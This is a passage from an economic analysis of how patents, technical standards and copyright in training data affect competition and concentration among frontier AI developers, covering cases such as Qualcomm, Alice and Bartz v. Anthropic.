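Lemley and Shapiro's model shows that hold-up can happen. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, looked for evidence of it in prices. They reasoned that if owners of essential patents were charging too much, manufacturers would invest less and fewer would enter the market. Quality-adjusted prices of products that depend on such patents would then fall more slowly than those of similar products that don't.

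They found the opposite. From 1997 to 2013, the prices of seven product types that rely on essential patents, including phones, televisions and laptops, fell by an average of 14 per cent a year after adjusting for inflation and quality. New cars, which also contain many patented inventions but don't have to work with one another, fell in price by less than 3 per cent a year. Electricity, economists' standard example of an industry prone to hold-up, barely changed in price.

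Electronics might simply improve faster than cars, so Galetovic and colleagues also compared digital products with one another. Digital watches, electronic test equipment and gaming machines contain similar chips but have less need to work with other devices. Their prices fell a quarter to a half as fast as those of products that depended on essential patents.

These comparisons cannot show how fast phone prices would have fallen without royalties. They also test whether royalties slow innovation, but a royalty can be too high without doing so. If prices would have fallen by 10 per cent a year without royalties, a royalty that always adds 10 per cent to the price makes every phone more expensive, but prices still fall by 10 per cent a year.

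A 2006 US Supreme Court ruling, *eBay v. MercExchange*, allowed a better test. It held that patent owners who win in court do not automatically get an injunction, which weakened the threat that drives Lemley and Shapiro's model. Galetovic and colleagues compared price trends before and after the ruling and did not detect a faster fall in industries that rely on essential patents than in others. This is evidence against a large effect, though the ruling applied only in the United States, and patent owners could still seek injunctions elsewhere, notably in Germany.

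The two sides also disagree about when a royalty is excessive. Elhauge (2008), in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, argues that the royalties in hold-up models are often below the best rate for society. Lemley and Shapiro's benchmark gives the inventor only half of the feature's expected value. If the inventor deserved all of it, the fair royalty in their example would be 40 cents, and the patent owner would get only 2 cents more than that through hold-up. Galetovic and Haber (2017), in *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory*, object that the theory conflates seizing the return on money already spent with charging a monopoly price.

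Companies with a stake in this debate have funded research on it. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP, most of which would like to pay less in royalties, funded Lemley and Shapiro's research. A working group on intellectual property at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, supported the research by Galetovic and colleagues.

### Qualcomm and the European proposal

In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Qualcomm, which owned many essential patents and also led the market for modem chips, which connect phones to the network. Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that had licensed its patents, and it refused to license rival chipmakers. Phone makers owed it a royalty on every phone, including those with a rival's chip.

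The FTC argued that this royalty worked as a surcharge on competitors. Suppose a Qualcomm chip costs $20 and the royalty is $10. If Qualcomm cuts the chip's price to $15 and raises the royalty to $15, its own customers still pay $30, but a phone maker that buys a rival's chip pays $5 more than before. A federal judge ruled for the FTC in 2019. An appeals court overturned her decision in 2020, reasoning that Qualcomm charged the same royalty whichever chip a phone contained and had no duty under antitrust law to license its rivals. The court held that any breach of the FRAND promise was a matter for contract and patent law. The FTC did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

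The example shows how a royalty that looks neutral can still favour a company that sells both the patents and the product. US antitrust law offers little protection against this, so manufacturers must rely mainly on the FRAND promise.

The European Commission tried to make that promise more precise. In April 2023 it proposed a public register of essential patents, with checks on a sample of them. It also proposed that experts suggest a FRAND royalty within nine months, before the parties could go to court. The suggestion would not have bound either side. Large patent owners such as Nokia and Ericsson opposed the plan, while many manufacturers supported it. The European Parliament backed it in 2024, but the member states did not agree on a position, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The Parliament later voted to challenge the withdrawal in court.

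### The year Bell's patents became free

The United States once went much further than FRAND. In 1949 the government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The government wanted to split off Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing company, but the Defense Department lobbied against it. A 1956 settlement kept Bell whole but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

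The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of those in force in the country. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured its effect by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's patents and closely matched patents with other owners. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

In an earlier version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), other companies' follow-on innovation rose by 17 per cent over the first five years, close to the 20 per cent that American chemists gained from the seized German patents. Start-ups and individual inventors increased theirs by 32 per cent, and large, old companies by only about 6 per cent. Large companies could probably have obtained licences anyway by offering patents in exchange, as the GSM manufacturers later did. Bell built less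 on its own inventions after the settlement, but the drop was smaller than the gain elsewhere. This result may not apply to other companies, because regulators already limited Bell's profits, so it had less to lose from free licensing.

Innovation did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the government had targeted with its lawsuit. Bell's local companies operated 85 per cent of the country's short-distance telephone facilities and bought their equipment from Western Electric. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* recounts that they also refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A start-up could use Bell's technology for free to build a telephone and still have no one to sell it to, because the settlement had left Bell in control of the complementary asset, the network.

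### What resembles a telecom standard in AI

Developers don't need a committee to agree on how to build a frontier model, so AI has standards mainly where models connect to other things. The simplest is the format programs use to send requests to a model over the internet. Many model developers copy OpenAI's format, which no standards body wrote, so that customers can switch to their models by changing a few lines of code. The developers pay no licence fee to use it.

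Agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, need more elaborate rules. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to let models connect to tools and data sources. Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 to let agents from different companies pass work to one another. Both companies have since handed their protocols to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software.

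Google and Anthropic license their protocols on far more generous terms than FRAND. Google released Agent2Agent under the Apache 2.0 licence, in which every contributor grants all users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that licence. Anthropic first released its Model Context Protocol under the MIT licence, which has no patent clause, but the project has been moving to Apache 2.0. A start-up can therefore adopt either protocol without paying or having patents to trade.

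These licences bind only the companies that contribute. Wi-Fi had a similar gap. Speedus, which was not on the standards body's list of companies that had given licensing assurances, claimed that wireless companies could hardly avoid its patents. Such a claim would be weaker against an agent protocol, because programmers can change software faster than manufacturers can change phones, but it would grow stronger as more businesses came to depend on one version.

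Anthropic and Google can afford to give the protocols away because they earn money from models, and every tool that connects makes a model more useful. But free protocols don't guarantee access to customers. A company with a popular AI assistant can follow an open protocol and still choose which outside agents the assistant will work with, much as Bell chose which telephones to connect. In that case, antitrust rules on access would matter more than the patent licence.

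Safety-testing standards could come closer to the telecom model, because a law can make them unavoidable. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for this purpose, and their rules allow patent owners to charge FRAND royalties. If a required test depended on a leading developer's patent, its rivals would have to pay that developer to prove that their models were safe.

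Some testing tools are already free. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for evaluating models, under the MIT licence. Other tools could follow the example of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages and generally requires companies that help write a standard to license their essential patents without royalties. Such a rule can discourage companies that depend on licensing income, as Qualcomm and Ericsson do in telecoms, from contributing. That would be a small problem for AI safety tests as long as most contributors earn their money from models. Contributors would have to accept the rule before regulators made the tests compulsory.

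## Software patents: thickets, lawsuits and new firms

A phone maker can look up which patents the owners consider essential to a standard, and most of those owners have promised to license them on FRAND terms. Software companies have neither a list like this nor a licensing promise to rely on. The United States made software patents easier to obtain and enforce in the 1990s and harder in 2014, and economists have used both changes to measure how patents affect new firms.

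### Why software patents overlap

A patent ends with numbered claims, which define what others may not do without the owner's permission. A drug claim can give the structure of a molecule, and a chemist can check whether a rival's pill contains it. A software claim usually describes a series of steps, such as receiving a request, comparing it with a stored profile and returning a ranked list. Programmers can write many different programs that carry out those steps, and nobody can be sure which infringe until a court decides what counts as a "profile". Two owners can also describe the same operation in different words. A product with hundreds of functions may therefore infringe many patents with different owners. Economists call such an overlapping set of patents a patent thicket.

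Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010), in *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, measured the patent thickets in 27 software markets, from fax programs to tax preparation. Between 1994 and 2004, the average market had about 2,400 relevant patents in force, and those patents cited the patents of about 600 different owners. Only a small fraction of the relevant patents would apply to any one product, but corporate patent lawyers told them that clearing a complex product for launch can mean reviewing thousands of patents.

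Even a thorough patent review leaves doubt. The patent office took 2.8 years on average to grant patents in these markets, while companies developed products in months, so a program could be on sale before the patent covering it was granted. Many granted patents are also weak. Cockburn and MacGarvie cite an estimate that courts invalidate half of litigated patents, but owners take only about one patent in a thousand to trial.

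### Defensive portfolios

Large companies build defensive portfolios, which are collections of patents kept mainly to deter lawsuits. Suppose a large company expects to gain $20 million by suing a rival of its own size, but the rival could countersue and cost it $25 million. The company does better to leave the rival alone or sign a cross-licence. If it sues a start-up that has no patents, it faces no countersuit, so the case is worth bringing whenever the expected gain exceeds the legal bill. The start-up then has to buy a licence, redesign its product or pay for a defence, and it has few customers over whom to spread the cost.

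At patent office hearings in 1994, most of the large hardware makers, including IBM, Apple and Intel, supported software patents, as did Microsoft, while Adobe, Oracle and many small developers opposed them. Cockburn and MacGarvie cite an estimate that software publishers owned only about 5 per cent of software patents, so a new software company often faced patents held by hardware makers. Once patents became easier to enforce, companies that had opposed them had to collect their own for defence, which added to the thicket for everyone else.

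### Fewer newcomers where patents are dense

Cockburn and MacGarvie tested whether patent thickets keep companies out of software markets. They used a directory of 19,306 companies that developed or sold software in the United States between 1990 and 2004, and recorded when companies entered each of the 27 markets. Markets with 10 per cent more relevant patents had 3 to 8 per cent less entry, after allowing for sales growth, the number of existing competitors, the quality of the patents and lasting differences between markets.

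That comparison could mislead. A market may have many patents simply because the companies already in it are good at inventing and hard to beat. Cockburn and MacGarvie therefore looked at changes in the law. Before 1996, software patents were secure mainly for programs that controlled machines or other physical processes. In 1996, patent office guidelines extended protection to most other software, and in 1998 an appeals court ruling, *State Street*, extended it to financial and business software such as billing programs. These changes strengthened existing patents without changing the inventions covered, and they affected different markets at different times.

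Patents deterred entry more after each change, but the increase was modest. A 10 per cent rise in the number of patents was associated with about 1 per cent less entry, on top of the earlier effect. For young companies that specialised in one type of software, the extra drop was about 3 per cent. The increase in deterrence appeared in the first few years after each change, when the patent office was still processing applications filed before the change. Established companies therefore could not have caused the increase by filing new patents against expected rivals.

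These smaller figures are the best estimate of the effect of the legal right itself, and the full 3 to 8 per cent probably includes other advantages of established companies. Thickets did not stop entry either. The average market grew from 74 companies in 1994 to 202 in 2004, though Cockburn and MacGarvie think it would have grown faster with fewer patents.

Companies with relevant patent applications were two to three times as likely to enter a market as similar companies without them. The gap shrank to about 45 per cent when Cockburn and MacGarvie allowed for the possibility that some companies are good at both inventing and entering markets. The gap did not widen when the law strengthened patents, so much of it probably reflects better technology. Thickets mattered less to companies with experience in other software markets, which suggests that complementary assets can partly make up for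 a lack of patents.

Patent thickets can slow a new company before it has a product to sell. Cockburn and MacGarvie (2007) found in *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms* that software start-ups in markets with denser thickets received their first venture capital later.

### Patent-holding companies

Some companies make no products and acquire patents to license them or sue. Lawyers call them non-practising entities, and critics call them patent trolls. A defensive portfolio is useless against them because they have no products that could infringe its patents, so they have no reason to fear a countersuit.

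Patent trolls could in principle help small inventors, who often cannot afford to sue a large company that copies them. In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) model both this possibility and a danger. If weak lawsuits are profitable, the cost of defending against them drives out some innovative firms that have infringed no patents.

The evidence from Cohen and colleagues mostly supports the pessimistic case. Patent-holding companies tended to sue firms with plenty of cash, even when the cash came from a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement. Cash was not a key driver of patent lawsuits by companies that make products, such as IBM and Intel. Firms that settled with a patent-holding company, or lost to one in court, then substantially reduced their innovative activity. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that much of the money reached the original inventors,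 or that innovation rose in the industries where patent-holding companies were most active. *Empirical Evidence on the Behavior and Impact of Patent Trolls*, a survey by Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2015), attributes the pursuit of cash mainly to large companies that buy patents in bulk, rather than to small inventors who enforce their own.

In these results, patent lawsuits burden successful companies more than they keep out new ones, since a start-up without cash is a poor target. A start-up may become a more attractive target when it raises money. Frontier AI developers hold billions of dollars from investors, so they are likely targets, but they can also afford to settle.

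### When judges strike down a patent

A patent blocks a later inventor only if the two sides fail to agree on a licence. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses a simple model to show how that can happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that an improvement to a patented program costs $10 million to develop. The developer knows whether it will be worth $12 million or $18 million, but the patent owner thinks the two equally likely. The developer would accept a fee of $2 million in either case, but a fee of $8 million only for the more valuable improvement. The higher fee would earn the owner $4 million on average, so the owner asks for it. Half of the improvements are then never made, although all of them were worth making.

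Without the patent nobody needs a licence, but developers may hold back for a different reason. If two companies both develop the improvement, only one can win the patent on it, and the other loses its $10 million. In the model, each company goes ahead with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between investing and not. For an improvement of value *v* and cost *s*, that probability is

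*p* = 2(*v* − *s*)/*v*,

and at least one company goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². This comes to 99 per cent for the $18 million improvement and 56 per cent for the $12 million one, or 77 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent under the patent. But if only one improvement in ten were worth $18 million, the owner would ask for the low fee. Every improvement would then go ahead under the patent, compared with 60 per cent without it. Theory therefore cannot settle whether patents block later work.

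To study this question, Galasso and Schankerman collected 1,357 decisions on patent validity made from 1983 to 2008 by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all American patent appeals. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39 per cent of them. They measured later innovation by counting how often other owners' patents cited the disputed patent over the next five years. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has invalidated them, so the measure can be used for both upheld and invalidated patents.

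A plain comparison of the two groups shows no difference in later citations. But owners may fight hardest for patents on the most promising technologies, which others would have cited often anyway, and this could hide the effect of losing a patent. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using the court's random assignment of three judges to each case and the wide differences between judges. The judge most lenient towards patent owners voted to invalidate in 24 per cent of cases, and the harshest in 76 per cent. For each case, they used the three judges' voting records in all other cases to calculate the probability of a majority against the patent. If the judges vote against patents 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time, that probability is 35 per cent. Because the assignment of judges is unrelated to the technology, any difference in citations that follows from it is an effect of the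 ruling.

The resulting rise in citations averaged about 50 per cent and began only after two years. That delay fits new inventors starting work better than publicity from the ruling. There was no rise for patents more than 15 years old, which had little protection left to lose.

The effect varies widely between industries. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that citations rose by 178 per cent in computers and communications, 203 per cent in electronics, and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. They attribute the difference to whether an industry's products combine many patented parts and whether its patents are spread among many owners. A drug developer usually negotiates over a few patents, while a software developer may need agreements with many owners, and any of those negotiations can fail.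 The electronics figure is the least secure because it is calculated from those two features, and Galasso and Schankerman found no significant effect when they analysed electronics cases alone.

Company size mattered just as much. The whole increase came from cases in which a large owner, with more than 102 recent patents, lost its patent. Citations by small companies, with fewer than five, then rose by about 520 per cent, mostly because more small companies began to build on the invention. Galasso and Schankerman found no significant effect for any other combination of owner size and citing company size. They suggest that small companies lack the patents to make counterthreats or to trade in a cross-licence. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a rise of about 50 per cent to one of more than twentyfold. The patents that reach this court are also unusually valuable,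 so the average software patent probably blocks much less.

### What a first patent does for a start-up

Patents can also help small companies grow. *What is a Patent Worth?*, by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, studies first-time applications by American start-ups since 2001. Like Sampat and Williams's work on gene patents, it relies on the chance that an application reaches a lenient examiner. Start-ups that won a patent because they got a lenient examiner had, on average, 55 per cent higher employment growth and 80 per cent higher sales growth five years later. They also went on to produce more and better inventions.

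The main reason was that a first patent made it easier to raise funds from venture capitalists, banks and the stock market. In a summary of the same research, Farre-Mensa and colleagues report that a second patent had no significant effect on raising venture capital. If patents worked mainly by excluding competitors, a second one should have helped too. The pattern fits better with the idea that a patent reassures investors who know little about a young company and lets its founders explain the invention without giving it away.

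The study covers all industries, while software firms in the survey of young companies mentioned earlier ranked patents last among their competitive advantages. The study also compares lottery winners with losers. Some of the winners' money might otherwise have gone to the losers, so start-ups as a group may gain less than the gap between winners and losers.

### After *Alice*

In 2014 the US Supreme Court weakened software patents across whole fields. CLS Bank had challenged Alice Corporation's patents on a computerised way to check that both sides of a financial deal could pay before it went through. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* the court held that using a middleman for this purpose was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Within three years, patent examiners had cited the ruling to reject more than 33,700 applications filed before it.

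Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, measured what happened to companies that already owned such patents. They trained a language model on rejected and successful applications, then used it to estimate how likely each of 642,678 existing patents was to fail in court. About 17 per cent looked likely to fail. They defined a company's exposure as

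exposure = Σ (value of each patent × its probability of failing) / annual sales.

Suppose a company has $50 million in sales and two patents worth $5 million each, one with an 80 per cent chance of failing and the other with a 20 per cent chance. Its exposure is 0.1. They compared companies with high and low exposure in the three years before and after 2014. The sample contains 3,402 publicly listed companies. A company counts as "small" if it is below the median size among its competitors. The table gives their main estimates for a company whose exposure is one standard deviation higher.

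| Outcome after *Alice* | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| New patents relative to sales | Down 68% | Down 51% |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | Down 31 percentage points | No significant change |
| Research spending relative to sales | Up 93% | No significant change |
| Money raised by similar new start-ups, relative to the company's sales | Up 105% | Smaller rise |
| Patent lawsuits against the company | Weak signs of a rise | Fewer |
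| Spending on buying companies with patents, relative to sales | No significant change | Down 19% |

Exposed large companies also grew their sales about 1.2 percentage points a year faster. Small companies lost market value and turned to secrecy, mentioning non-disclosure agreements about 46 per cent more often in their annual reports. When Acikalin and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead of estimated market value, small companies' profit share fell by 19 percentage points and research spending rose by 56 per cent. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because several of the measures are divided by sales. Such measures swing widely for companies with little revenue, and falling sales alone would make research spending appear to rise.

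Acikalin and colleagues attribute large companies' gains to the resources they have besides patents. A large company can adopt a small rival's idea without buying the rival, and it already has the customers and sales staff to profit from the idea. It also avoids many lawsuits, including those from patent-holding companies.

### Who gains from software patents

These studies appear to disagree about small companies because they look at different groups. Galasso and Schankerman counted those that wanted to build on someone else's invention. Acikalin and colleagues studied those that already owned patents and lost protection, and Farre-Mensa and colleagues studied start-ups trying to win their first patent. Both bodies of evidence show that weaker patents let in more newcomers, since venture-backed start-ups moved into the exposed markets after *Alice*, as Cockburn and MacGarvie's results would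 predict. Software patents therefore help small companies that own them and hurt those that need to use patents owned by others.

When the Federal Circuit strikes down one patent, a small company can build on the invention and still patent its improvement. After *Alice*, many companies gained access to others' ideas but could no longer patent their own improvements.

For large companies, the two bodies of evidence partly conflict. Galasso and Schankerman found that a large company's patents can keep small followers away, yet large companies did better when a whole field lost protection. Both findings can be true if a large company benefits from its own patents but bears the costs of other companies' patents through lawsuits and acquisitions. Google, Amazon and Microsoft backed CLS Bank's side before the Supreme Court, while IBM, which had long earned money from licensing its patents, backed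 Alice.

So software patents are probably not the reason the largest software companies stay dominant. They can raise the cost of entry for a newcomer with no patents, but abolishing them would remove one of the few defences a small inventor has against a company with far more customers. Frontier developers resemble the large companies in these studies, because they would keep their computing power and customers if their patents disappeared. A start-up selling a new technique for training models lacks both, so it would have to rely on a patent, if it could get one, or on secrecy.

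## Copyright in training data

Authors, newspapers, photographers and record labels own most of the copyright in a frontier model's training data, so copyright's effect on the concentration of frontier AI depends on which developers can afford to pay them or fight them in court.

Training involves copying at several steps. A developer downloads a book or web page, stores it, strips out the formatting and feeds the text through the model. Copyright does not cover the facts, ideas or style that the model picks up, but each stored copy may infringe. Most lawsuits over training data are about whether the law excuses those copies.

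### What American courts have decided

The main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. According to Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training a generative model does not automatically qualify as fair use.

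The next month, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their text for users, so he did not rule on that.

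The piracy claim was enough to threaten Anthropic because American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss. The company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama models was fair use, even though Meta had taken the books from pirate sites. He made clear that the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence, as *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) points out. His main concern was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones, and readers may buy those instead, even if the model never repeats a sentence from the originals. Judge William Alsup had rejected this argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren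 to write well creates competition for authors.

The two judges agreed that losing the fees authors might have earned from selling training licences does not count as harm to their market. Counting those fees would be circular, because developers need to pay them only if the law already requires a licence. But in February 2025 the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had held that harm to a potential market for AI training data does count, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If appeals courts agree with him, every licence that a large developer buys will be evidence that such a market exists. Developers that cannot afford licences would then find it harder to claim fair use.

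*Ross* was about a search engine for lawyers, built by Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The drafters took thousands of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the passage they labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The trial judge found that the memos followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

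On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had copied Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor. The court ruled against Ross even though it never showed the headnotes to its users. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

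The ruling has limited reach. Ross's system answered questions by returning passages from public court opinions rather than generating text. A chatbot also seldom competes with any one novel as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw, though it may compete with a newspaper or a reference work. The decision binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners can often sue them there. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in generative-AI cases almost immediately.

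Both sides of the fair use debate treat *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as important. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, which may be nearly the case for a short summary of a legal rule.

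American law on AI training was still unsettled when *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reviewed the cases in early November 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 American lawsuits by late March. That month, the White House told Congress that it considers training on copyrighted works to be fair use, but that the courts should decide.

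### Opt-outs, exceptions and compulsory licences

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns. Copyright owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website, but the opt-out does not apply to universities and museums doing scientific research. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

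Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright law has let companies copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the purpose is not to let people enjoy the works themselves. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner, as when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

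In December 2025, a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, without giving owners the right to refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their commercial AI systems to a single body, which would distribute the money to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, India's software industry association, objected and asked for a copyright exception that let owners opt out.

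| Place | Can a developer train without permission? | Can the owner refuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unsettled; two trial judges allowed it for books | Unsettled | By agreement |
| European Union | Yes, on lawfully accessed works | Yes, by opting out, except against research organisations | By agreement after an opt-out |
| Japan | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Rarely | Usually none |
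| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Yes | By agreement |
| India (proposed) | Yes, on lawfully accessed works | No | A set share of revenue |

These differences matter less to a company that can choose where to train. In November 2025 the English High Court ruled that an image model Stability AI had trained abroad was not an infringing copy when it entered Britain. The ruling is under appeal. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assesses the economic effects of possible reforms, reports no known frontier training in British data centres. British companies' share of notable new models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to zero in 2025, though energy costs and a shortage of chips may also have contributed. The assessment suggests that British copyright law may affect small British companies that only adapt existing models more than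 it affects large American developers, because the small companies may find it harder to move their training overseas.

### Who signs licences

Developers began to buy training licences from large publishers in 2023, when OpenAI signed a deal for part of the Associated Press's news archive. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. The British assessment found that most reported deals were between large owners and large developers. In 2024 British content companies made about 14 major deals with just four AI companies, all American.

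*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists the terms of 24 of the largest data deals. OpenAI will pay News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. These are small sums for the buyers. News Corp's $50 million a year is about 0.4 per cent of the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. Only 7 of the 24 deals pay the people who created the material.

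The British assessment also notes that most deals cover material that is private or behind a paywall. Buyers pay for access as well as permission to copy. If copyright disappeared, the owners of such archives could still charge for access, as Celera did with its gene data.

### Half a million books at three prices

The *Bartz* settlement shows that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small developer than on a large one. It covers roughly 500,000 books at $3,000 each, though this was a payment for past piracy and not a market price for a licence. Licensing the same books at the $5,000 a title that Microsoft agreed to pay the publisher HarperCollins would cost about $2.5 billion. *Bartz* also allows developers to buy used copies and scan them, which the table assumes costs $20 a book.

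| Way of obtaining 500,000 books | Total cost | Share of OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue | Compared with a start-up's funding of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and scan, at $20 each | $10 million | Less than 0.1% | 10% |
| Pay the *Bartz* settlement, at $3,000 each | $1.5 billion | About 12% | 15 times |
| License at the HarperCollins price, $5,000 each | $2.5 billion | About 19% | 25 times |

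Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI, and the settlement cost it nearly a third of its annual revenue, then running at a little over $5 billion. But it had raised $13 billion from investors days earlier. A start-up with $100 million that had pirated the same books would have gone bankrupt even at the statutory minimum of $750 a work, or $375 million in total.

If *Bartz* stands, developers can build a large library for the price of second-hand books, and copyright adds little to the cost of entry. If appeals courts require licences, these could cost more than the roughly $1 billion that Goldstein and Salib estimate for training a leading model. A start-up would probably get a bulk discount and could reduce the cost further by licensing fewer books, but it would then train on less text than its established rivals.

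India's proposed royalty would avoid this problem, because every developer would pay the same share of its revenue whatever its size. But copyright owners could not hold out for a better price, and a committee may set the rate badly.

### Exclusive deals and refusals

Exclusive licences could shut rivals out of a source, but they are rare. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is the only content licence that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list as exclusive. Owners usually prefer to license the same archive to several buyers, and an exclusive buyer would have to pay enough to make up for the lost sales. A rival can also get the same news from other newspapers, since copyright does not cover facts.

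Companies can also gain an advantage in training data by owning its source. Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for many of the leading developers, and some of them then moved their work to other suppliers. Google trains models on videos from YouTube, which it owns, and YouTube's terms restrict training by others. According to the British assessment, a site must give some web crawlers access in order to appear in search results. A publisher that wants to keep its search traffic may therefore have to let a search company collect pages that it would refuse to a newcomer.

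Copyright gives an owner the most power over a company it competes with, since the owner can refuse to license at any price. This happened to Ross, which three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded after entering an IBM competition. Ross advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and by the late 2010s some law firms had switched to it from Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, and Ross then obtained the headnotes through LegalEase. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

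Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. That December, Ross announced it would close at the end of January 2021, saying the suit had prevented it from raising more money or finding a buyer. No court ruled that Ross had infringed until February 2025, four years after it closed. The cost and uncertainty of the lawsuit ended Ross's business, and would have done so even if Ross had eventually won.

Ross could probably have avoided the suit. The court opinions were free, and it was already paying people to write memos about them, so it could have paid them to write their own questions. Another start-up, Casetext, competed with Westlaw in AI legal research until Thomson Reuters bought it in 2023 for $650 million. Headnotes were therefore not essential for entering the market. But other small companies evidently saw a threat to themselves, because a group of them filed a brief supporting Ross's appeal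 under the name Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025).

### Training that newcomers cannot repeat

Established developers collected much of their text before website owners began to object. Reddit once let crawlers copy its discussions and now requires permission. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has begun to block AI crawlers by default unless the crawlers' owners pay. By one estimate in the British assessment, 79 per cent of the top news sites have some protection against AI scraping. European opt-outs also put new developers at a disadvantage, since there are more of them every year and a new developer has to respect them all.

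A company that copied these pages earlier may still have them, and it certainly has the experience of training on them. Courts can order files deleted more easily than they can undo what a developer has learned. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to delete its pirated books but not to withdraw any of its models.

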